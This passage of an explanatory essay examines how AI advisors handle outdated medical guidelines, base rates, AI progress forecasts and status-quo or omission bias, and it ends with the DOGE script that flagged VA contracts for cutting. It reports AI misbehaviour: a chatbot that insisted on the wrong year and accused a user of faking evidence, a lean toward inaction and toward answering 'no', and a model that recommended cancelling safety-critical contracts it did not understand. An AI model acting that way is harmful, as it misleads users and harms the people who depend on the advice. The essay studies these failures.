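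Two other findings fit this account. In MedRevQA, average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year, although the models' training data ran to about 2023. Guan and colleagues found a similar gradual decline for newer guidelines, whereas a training cutoff alone would have caused a sudden drop. Scarcity of text may also help explain GPT-5's weaker results on very old court cases, which modern writers seldom discuss.

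The link between frequency and outdated answers is still a hypothesis. OLMo 2, the only model whose training text the researchers could search, gave the fewest outdated answers of the eight. Newer models have replaced all eight, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the proposed cause would apply to any model trained on the web's accumulated text.

How much this matters depends on how fast a field changes. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked experts to recheck the answers in MedGUIDE, a set of cancer questions published in 2025. They found that 92.2% of the answers on the main type of liver cancer still matched the latest guideline, but only 43.8% of those on the most common type of lung cancer did. As with court precedents, how much to discount older guidance for its age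 depends on the topic.

The outdated answer key also meant that when Huang and colleagues trained a small model on current guidelines, its score on the lung cancer questions fell from 32.7% to between 23% and 29%, depending on the format of the training questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the same questions. Since fewer than half of the expected answers were still current, it must have given the outdated answer to at least 41% of the questions. A high score on an old test can therefore be a bad sign, but this result does not prove that the model would have given outdated advice to a doctor, because the questions may not always have offered the current answer as a choice.

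### Recalling what doctors used to believe

To understand why a rule exists, a reformer often has to know what people believed when they made it. Guan and colleagues tested this kind of recall in AI systems with TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions based on changes between guideline versions. Each question offers the current advice, the outdated advice, two wrong answers and "I do not know". It also names the guideline's year, so changing the year can change the correct answer.

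The models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on historical guidance as on current guidance. GPT-5, for example, answered about 80% of the current questions correctly but 38% of the historical ones. GPT-4.1 answered 27% of the historical questions correctly, hardly better than choosing at random among the four medical answers.

This seems to conflict with the idea that training data contains too much old advice. One explanation is that models learn advice without reliably learning when it applied, so they would tend to give the answer they have learned best, regardless of the year in the question. Some of the current guidelines in the test also date from as far back as 2008, so people have had many years to repeat them.

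A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers took guidelines that had changed once and asked models whether they agreed with the old and new statements for each year from 2000 to 2026. The answers should switch when the new guideline appears. GPT-5's answers switched once, at the right time, for 3.6% of the guidelines. For 12.7%, it accepted the new statement and rejected the old one in every year, and for most of the rest its answers switched back and forth with no clear pattern. The test is strict, because each guideline involves 54 answers and a few errors can break the pattern.

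A patient who wants treatment today loses little if the model lacks the advice from 2015, but a hospital that wants to know why it adopted its heparin rule thirty years ago needs the guidance from that time. If the advisor explains the rule using today's knowledge, it may give a reason that nobody had in the 1990s, much as the lawyers Holmes described invented policies to explain an old contract rule. It may also call the rule foolish when it was sensible given what people knew.

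TempoMed-Bench covers what a guideline recommended and not why, so it does not measure this failure directly. But a model that cannot identify the advice from a given year is unlikely to explain the reasons for it correctly. The hospital should give the advisor documents from the period rather than rely on its memory.

Where no such documents survive, a method proposed in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) may help. Before answering a question about an earlier date, the model lists the relevant facts with their years. This is meant to keep later knowledge out of the answer, and it might also help people notice when a supposed reason for a rule is newer than the rule. The method cannot supply facts that the model never learned.

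### What searching for current documents fixes

An AI advisor that can search does not have to rely only on its training. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 access to two biomedical systems, ToolUniverse and Biomni, which can look up guidelines and research papers.

| System | Correct on current guidance | Correct on historical guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
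| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |

In the best case, searching removed about a quarter of GPT-5's errors on current guidance, and it helped more with the historical questions. The other changes on current guidance were small enough that they may be due to chance. Even the best system got nearly half of the historical questions wrong.

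In one case, GPT-5 answered wrongly even though its search had found the correct Spanish guideline on a rare tumour of the digestive tract, along with several other documents. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to conflicts between the sources.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of Google's smaller Gemini models on 630 patient scenarios about advice that BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, had revised between December 2025 and September 2026. Without help, the models followed the new advice in 70.9% of cases on average. Web search raised that figure by 4.6 percentage points, less than a third of the 15.0-point gain from supplying the revised text directly.

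When the researchers supplied the superseded edition instead, every model did worse than it had with no document. The models do not seem to treat old guidance consistently. They largely follow the text they are given, so whoever chooses the documents also does much to decide how much weight past guidance gets. The study is limited because Gemini models wrote the scenarios and graded the answers as well as taking the test, and because it did not include Google's largest models.

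It is better for a hospital to keep superseded policies in the files its advisor searches, each marked with its date, its status and the policy that replaced it, than to delete them. Deleting them would improve answers about what nurses should do today, but it would also remove the best evidence of why the rules exist. With labeled files, the advisor can use the current version to state the rule and the older ones to explain how it came about.

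Staff also need to know which document an answer came from. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports that GPT-5 detected guideline content 86.9% of the time but gave the correct guideline title only 27.7% of the time. A nurse who receives sound advice with the wrong guideline title cannot easily check whether the advice is still current.

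The hospital also can't rely on the model to judge when its knowledge is too old. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models had more than one partial training cutoff, and that a model's stated cutoff date can be wrong. An AI advisor should look up the current version of any guideline that changes often, even when it appears to know the answer.

### When the current sources disagree

Even the latest guideline may be behind the evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, points out that medical societies update their guidelines infrequently because each revision requires many experts to meet. In the meantime, doctors have to reconcile the official advice with newer studies. An AI advisor that retrieves only guidelines will miss those studies. If it retrieves everything, it has to decide which source to believe.

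Current models are poor at choosing the best-supported conclusion when medical studies conflict. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, short sets of research summaries for which expert reviewers had already chosen the best-supported conclusion. Where the studies truly contradicted one another, the models reached the reviewers' conclusion in 4% to 34% of cases, even when told about the conflict and how to handle it. In 69% of the analysed failures, the model did not commit to a main conclusion.

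Declining to choose is sometimes right, but the reviewers had kept only conflicts where they thought one side had clearly better support. The studies of double checks also seem to conflict, and an advisor that reports only that the evidence is mixed doesn't help the head of nursing. The advisor should point out that the simulation and the ward studies looked at different kinds of check, so she can find out which kind her nurses do.

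## How AI forecasters use base rates

An advisor can look up the replacement for a superseded guideline, but nobody publishes a correction when a base rate goes out of date. If a hospital finished 60% of its past equipment projects on time, that figure stays in its records even when the projects change. An AI advisor forecasting from it has to decide which past projects still resemble the present one.

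### Starting from a base rate and adjusting

Skilled forecasters often start with the base rate, which is how frequently similar things have happened, and then adjust for what is different about the case. Suppose a hospital's head of nursing wants to know whether new scanner software will be running on every ward by June. Her AI advisor finds that 12 of the hospital's last 20 equipment projects finished on time, so the base rate is 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The supplier has already delivered a working test version, which in the past was twice as common among projects that finished on time as among those that finished late. This doubles the odds to 3 to 1, which raises the forecast to 75%.

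Another analyst counts only the eight projects that changed software on every ward at once. Two of those finished on time, a base rate of 25%. The same adjustment for the test version raises the forecast to 40%. The analyst and the advisor agree on every fact about the project, but only one of them would book the training for June.

The narrower class resembles the present project more closely, but it contains only eight cases. If one more of them had finished on time, the forecast would have been 55%. A forecaster could also count the same evidence twice. If all eight projects had early test versions, their base rate already reflects that advantage and needs no further adjustment for it.

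There is no formula for choosing the right reference class, but an advisor can show the forecast under each plausible class and explain what the choice between them depends on. Here, it depends on whether changing every ward at once makes delays more likely, which the staff who worked on the earlier projects may well know.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a forecast of 70% for something that happens scores 0.09. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

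The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead. GPT-4.5, the best model tested in Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, scored 0.101. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

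ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from published series, such as whether it will be warmer at a French weather station next week than today. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. AI systems caught up on dataset questions first, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, suggests that they are particularly well suited to looking up data and establishing base rates. The series largely supplies the reference class for these questions. For example, a forecaster can count how often the temperature rose over the same week in earlier years.

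Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts were made in 2024 by people working mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems are forecasting or just copying market prices. ForecastBench shows its forecasters the current market price, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 ForecastBench forecasters against the prices they saw. Of those with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none, including the superforecasters' median forecast, did significantly better after allowing for the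 number of tests. The result therefore does not favour people over machines, but it does mean that a good score on market questions is little evidence of how an advisor will do on a hospital's own questions, which have no market price.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares AI systems with people forecasting at the same time. The table uses the scores from Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A negative score means that a team of the best bots did worse than Metaculus's professional forecasters.

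| Season | Bot team's score | Was the professionals' lead significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot in the summer. A team of the top ten bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. An institution that averages every available AI forecast may therefore do worse than one that first checks which systems are accurate.

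De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes changing his mind about whether the best language models can compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier he had written that they could not. By August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup.

Advice usually needs a conditional forecast, though. The head of nursing wants to know how many errors will reach patients if she drops the second check, compared with how many will if she keeps it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the open problems. Alexander thinks AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but researchers still need to learn how far that success carries over to other kinds.

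### Telling a model to start from the base rate

Leaderboards score only the final probability, so they do not show how a model used the base rate. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 100 ForecastBench questions with 38 different prompts. One prompt simply asked for a probability, while another asked for the historical frequency of similar events and told the model to adjust from there.

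| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would turn out this way | −0.014 | 15.2 points |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 | 13.9 points |
| Plain question | 0 | 13.4 points |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |

The gains in the first two rows are small and were not significant in the main analysis. They were significant in a simpler analysis that didn't account for many of the forecasts being about the same questions. In a second study, combining the two base-rate prompts improved the score by only 0.004, which could easily be chance.

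Asking for Bayesian reasoning made forecasts significantly less accurate in both analyses. This seems odd, because Bayes' rule prescribes starting from a base rate and adjusting it for evidence. The models may have invented precise-looking numbers for each step and become overconfident. Their forecasts did move further from 50%, but asking for step-by-step reasoning also made forecasts more extreme without reducing accuracy, so more extreme forecasts alone cannot explain the loss of accuracy.

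These models date from 2024 and were given only the question. Their average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, not far from the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. If a model's base rate is wrong, telling it to start from that rate helps little. Research and better system design seem to help more than prompt wording. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that the software around a model, which organises its searches and combines its forecasts, can improve results as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying model.

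*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market, in which the leading models at the time were overconfident and mostly did worse than they would have by always giving the base rate. Suppose a model gives 90% to each of 100 events and 60 of them happen. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, is 0.33, while someone who said 60% every time would score 0.24.

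Results like these show poor accuracy but not its cause, since a model can forecast poorly either by neglecting the base rate or by relying on it too much. To tell which, researchers could keep the description of a case fixed and change only the base rate. Suppose the details of a case double the odds that a project will be late. If 10% of similar projects were late, the forecast should be 18%, and if 40% were late, it should be 57%. A model that answers 35% both times is neglecting the base rate, while one that answers 10% and 40% is ignoring the details of the case. Researchers could also add that the supplier changed last year, to see whether the model gives the older projects less weight.

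### When the latest figure beats a longer record

When conditions change, forecasters sometimes do better with a very short record of past data. Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu. Google's engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries, and the model matched official figures closely in its first test. It then missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. A later version with about 160 variables overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013, and Google shut the service down in 2015.

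*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends, over the period from March 2007 to August 2015, with a simple rule that predicts this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal last week's official figure. The team included Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist known for his work on simple decision rules.

| Forecast | Average error, in percentage points |
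|---|---|
| Last week's official figure | 0.20 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 |
| Same week of the previous year | 0.73 |

Officials later corrected some of the weekly figures, so a forecaster at the time would not have had the final numbers. In the weeks for which the first published figures survive, using them gives an error of 0.27 for the simple rule and 0.42 for Google.

The researchers attribute part of the difference to the long record Google used to train its model. In those years flu peaked in winter, but swine flu spread in summer. People also searched for flu because they had seen it in the news. The rule based on last week's figure was wrong whenever flu rose or fell, but it caught up a week later.

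In a commentary on the study, Castle accepts that complex models should have to beat simple rules, but doubts that simplicity made this rule accurate. Adaptability, the alternative raised in her title, seems the better explanation. A statistical model that also used last week's figure and was updated every week did about as well as the simple rule. Using last year's figure is just as simple, but did much worse.

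The rule looked only a week ahead, and each weekly figure summarised so many visits to doctors that chance hardly affected it. Many forecasters lack these advantages. A hospital that has run 20 drills on its new pumps also has a recent figure, but chance affects it much more, so giving old cases partial weight is still useful there.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

AI has changed faster than almost anything else, so forecasting its progress is a hard test of how to use the past. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this progress with the *50% time horizon*. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) define it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to models. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and it had been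 doubling roughly every seven months.

Someone forecasting the horizon for November 2026, twenty months later, could choose from several past trends. If the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every d months, the forecast is 2^(20/d) hours.

| What the forecaster assumes | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour |
| The trend since 2019, doubling every 7 months | 7 hours |
| The trend during 2025, doubling about every 4.4 months | 23 hours |

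The last row uses the doubling time of 135 days that Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gives in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. That estimate was not yet available in March 2025, so nobody could have made the forecast then. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The recent growth rate was a much better guide to this result than the recent level. Using the latest figure as the forecast worked for flu, but it fails badly here because the forecast looks twenty months ahead and the figure keeps rising.

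The 27 hours and the one hour are not strictly comparable. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes, so METR had to add longer ones as models improved. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added far longer tasks, along with more open-ended work. People who will spend a week on a test are hard to find, so the human times for long tasks are more often estimates than measurements.

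The estimates also depend on the method of analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. In November 2026 the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Even if such an error affected only the newest horizon, it would fall from 27 hours to about 12, still well above the seven hours the old trend predicts.

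Two tenfold increases in an AI system's time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were hardly easier for the systems than 30-minute tasks. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An older trend that includes the easier rise may not measure the same thing as a newer one.

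### Forecasts that were too slow and forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters with excellent general records have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a large tournament on long-term risks, with some questions about AI benchmarks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored significantly higher than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters underestimated the progress most. Their habit of expecting slow change, which serves them well on many political questions, may have made their AI forecasts worse.

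The institute's later panel of AI experts also expected slower progress in mathematics than occurred. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, less than a year later, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. One early success does not refute a 60% forecast, but if the chance were the same every year, 60% over fifteen years would mean only about 6% in the first.

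One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

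Some people who expected sudden acceleration overestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion thread, commenters compared GPT-5 with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. One noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on a software engineering test by the end of August, and that the best score was about 75%.

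A year later, the same scenario looked too slow on a different measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that this speed-up came several months earlier than in the scenario.

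Ajeya Cotra may have revised her forecast too soon. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon for any AI model was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original median, although the new tasks are harder and the old tasks might have produced a higher figure. As she noted, the estimate that changed her mind had an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. A single recent result deserves less weight when it is that uncertain, even in a fast-changing field.

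Others expect the fast trend to end. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the recent pace partly to companies rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a company's total computing budget, it can no longer grow faster than that budget. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November doubling time shows no sign that the slowdown had begun, but an advisor can watch how large reinforcement learning's share becomes.

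### Electricity, computers and recent trends

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use a different reference class. They compare AI with earlier technologies that changed the whole economy, such as electricity and computers. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

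Some forecasters take their base rates from electricity and computers. These are only two cases, and neither technology could help install itself, as AI increasingly can. Forecasters who extrapolate recent trends instead treat AI as its own reference class and use measurements of it since about 2019. These measurements are numerous, but they cover only a few years and mostly the kinds of work that are easiest to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because a computer can check their answers automatically.

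The models are weaker on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This does not refute METR's measurements, because benchmark tasks differ so much from the companies' own work. But it is a strong reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to replace an employee for 27 hours.

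Much of the disagreement about the pace of change arises because people are predicting different quantities. Capability is what the best system can do, while adoption is how far people have changed their work to use it. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. Over the same period, the share of hospitals that let AI check a prescription might rise from 10% to 25%. Someone who predicted rapid change in capability and someone who predicted slow change in adoption could both be right.

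The two views conflict over whether AI will shorten the delay. AI companies can adopt their own tools immediately, and METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the acceleration it found at Anthropic. Hospitals have to train staff, satisfy regulators and connect new software to old records, so progress inside an AI company may be a poor guide to the pace of change in a hospital.

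An advisor therefore needs to ask which kind of change a practice depends on. The second reading of a drug label becomes unnecessary when the hospital's own wards have working scanners, so the slow adoption of earlier technologies is a sensible starting point. A rule that gives the hospital 30 days to install security updates depends on how quickly an attacker can exploit a flaw. One attacker with the newest tools is enough to make that rule dangerous, so the fast capability trend is the safer reference class.

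### Models that misjudge the date

A model can also use an outdated base rate because it is wrong about the current date. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user who wanted to see the second *Avatar* film that it had not come out yet, and insisted that the year was 2022. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that Google's Gemini 3 rejected his evidence that it was 2025 and accused him of faking it. He had forgotten to turn on its search tool, and the model accepted the date once it could search.

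These anecdotes do not show how often current models make this mistake. The likely cause is that a model's training data stop at some point, and without other information the model treats the end of the data as the present. Rapid change makes this worse, because true news from after that point can look improbable given what the model has learned. When a model dismisses such a report as a hoax, its base rate for hoaxes may be sound, but it may be wrong about what year it is.

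Knowing the date helps even when a model cannot search. Suppose a model's training data end in January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, and someone asks in November what the best systems can do. The model will answer five hours if it assumes no time has passed. Once it accounts for the ten months since January, the seven-month doubling trend gives about 13 hours and the faster trend of 2025 gives about 24. An advisor can give the user that range and explain that its information ends in January, but it should search for the current figure before anyone acts on the estimate.

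## AI advice on keeping or removing rules, contracts and code

An AI advisor with accurate, current facts can still lean towards keeping or removing a rule, contract or piece of code. In humans, status quo bias favours leaving things alone, and so does *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. *CogBias* (2026) notes that psychologists have separated the two biases in experiments.

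The two biases can conflict. If the heparin rule were due to lapse in June unless the hospital renewed it, status quo bias would favour renewing it, while omission bias would favour doing nothing and letting it lapse. Both biases favour keeping an ordinary rule, which stays in force until somebody repeals it.

### Experiments on doing nothing

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024; published in the journal PNAS in 2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared how 285 Americans and four language models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set self-interest against the common good.

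*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that in the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people.

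In two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no". The researchers used dilemmas adapted from Reddit and asked both whether it was wrong to do something and whether it was wrong not to. The average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models.

Both biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, while the version without that training and one trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. This comparison covers only one family of models.

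Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested 13 models, some of them newer, on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver says to. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. If the driver does nothing, the deer is left to suffer in the first version and dies in the second, so choosing to do nothing in both cannot reflect a view about what is best for the deer. The table gives results for seven of the models.

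| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Most models leaned towards inaction, but the last three in the table leaned slightly or clearly towards action. GPT-4o was also in Cheung's study, so the lean may depend on the scenarios as well as the model. The rates would also be lower on an ordinary mix of dilemmas. The researchers picked scenarios on which moral theories disagreed, and on these the eight models in their main test chose inaction in both versions 30% of the time, compared with 17% on a random sample.

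The wording of the prompt changed that 30% a lot. It fell to 14% when the models reasoned step by step, and to 21% when they stated a moral principle before answering. It rose to 40% when they gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, and to 57% when, instead of arguing against it, they imagined the default reversed.

That last result is evidence against trying to correct an advisor's bias by adding the reversal test to its prompt. The researchers suspect that a model that commits to inaction early then generates reasons to support it. Presenting the two versions in separate conversations is safer, and is how the researchers measured the bias.

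### Inaction or the word "no"

In the OMIT scenarios, doing nothing always means answering "no", so a model that favours the word "no" would appear to have omission bias. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these effects in 1.35 million trials with ten newer models. Huang asked the models whether they approved of an action or opposed it, and varied the order and labels of the answers. On Huang's scale, a model that always answered "no" would score −1. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and its position as the last answer accounted for the other −0.21. Turning reasoning on moved the score 0.70 towards zero.

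GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no preference for either word, but it tended to agree with whatever the question proposed, even when the answer labels were neutral. A model like this might agree in one session that the hospital should drop the second check and in another that the hospital should keep it.

These effects are easier to avoid when the model states its decision in its own words. When Huang's models did this, two other models classified the decisions and agreed on 99.3% of them. The head of nursing should therefore ask for a recommendation in a sentence or two instead of a yes or no.

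All of these experiments used moral dilemmas, and most told the model to pick one of two answers, so they are weak evidence about how an AI advisor will treat an old rule when the advisor can read files and suggest a pilot test.

### A script for cutting veterans' contracts

In February 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, a software engineer named Sahil Lavingia wrote a script that used OpenAI models to find contracts to cancel. Lavingia worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk then ran, and had no experience in health care or government. He finished the script's first version on his second day. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and prompts and showed them to experts in AI and government purchasing.

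The script had a model extract details such as the contract's value, then decide whether the contract was "munchable", meaning dispensable. The prompt contained instructions to spare contracts for direct patient care and to flag those for work that VA staff could do, diversity programmes and "soft services". Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of the analysis, shows that the prompt also exempted computer systems "directly supporting patient care".

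The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. It had to judge whether prices were reasonable, but the prompt contained no information about how the VA works, which contracts the law requires, or what a reasonable price would be.

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica and its experts found serious errors:

- The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.
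- It flagged internet service for VA offices as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care".
- It flagged part of the VA's own system for buying goods and services.
- It flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, after recording every detail of the contract as "not found".

The model's rationale for cancelling the ceiling lift contract was that there was no evidence of "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support", and it assumed the contract was for administrative services. The contract describes the lifts as "critical safety devices". The model treated its failure to find a purpose as a reason to cancel, which is the mistake Chesterton warned against.

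The mistake is worse when the search was so limited. Suppose 90% of contracts are essential, but only 30% of those explain why in their opening pages, and dispensable contracts never do. If the model finds no explanation there, the chance that the contract is essential falls only to

(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.86

ProPublica found that the prompt's only clarifications in response to past errors addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought one of these probably followed a complaint from DOGE that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. If reviewers correct the script only when it misses a contract that could be cut, each revision makes it more likely to flag contracts the hospital needs.

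Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and blamed a lack of time and proper tools. He said that VA staff had corrected the contract values and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. A VA spokesman called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said contracting experts and senior staff checked each decision several times.

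It is unclear how much protection those checks gave. Before Lavingia arrived, VA staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel, and one email limited them to 255 characters. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the script's list that the VA later cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research. Officials may have cancelled some of them for reasons unrelated to the script.

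Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 cancelled VA contracts, according to ProPublica. The VA's own lists had dozens fewer and contained significant errors. Senators asked for a federal watchdog to investigate. The VA declined to say whether it would keep using the script.

The case shows that an AI advisor will recommend removing things it knows nothing about if its instructions make removal the default. It does not show that the models were inclined to cut contracts, because the instructions told them what to look for, and nobody is known to have run the same contracts through a prompt that asked which ones the VA must keep.

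### Coding agents and old code

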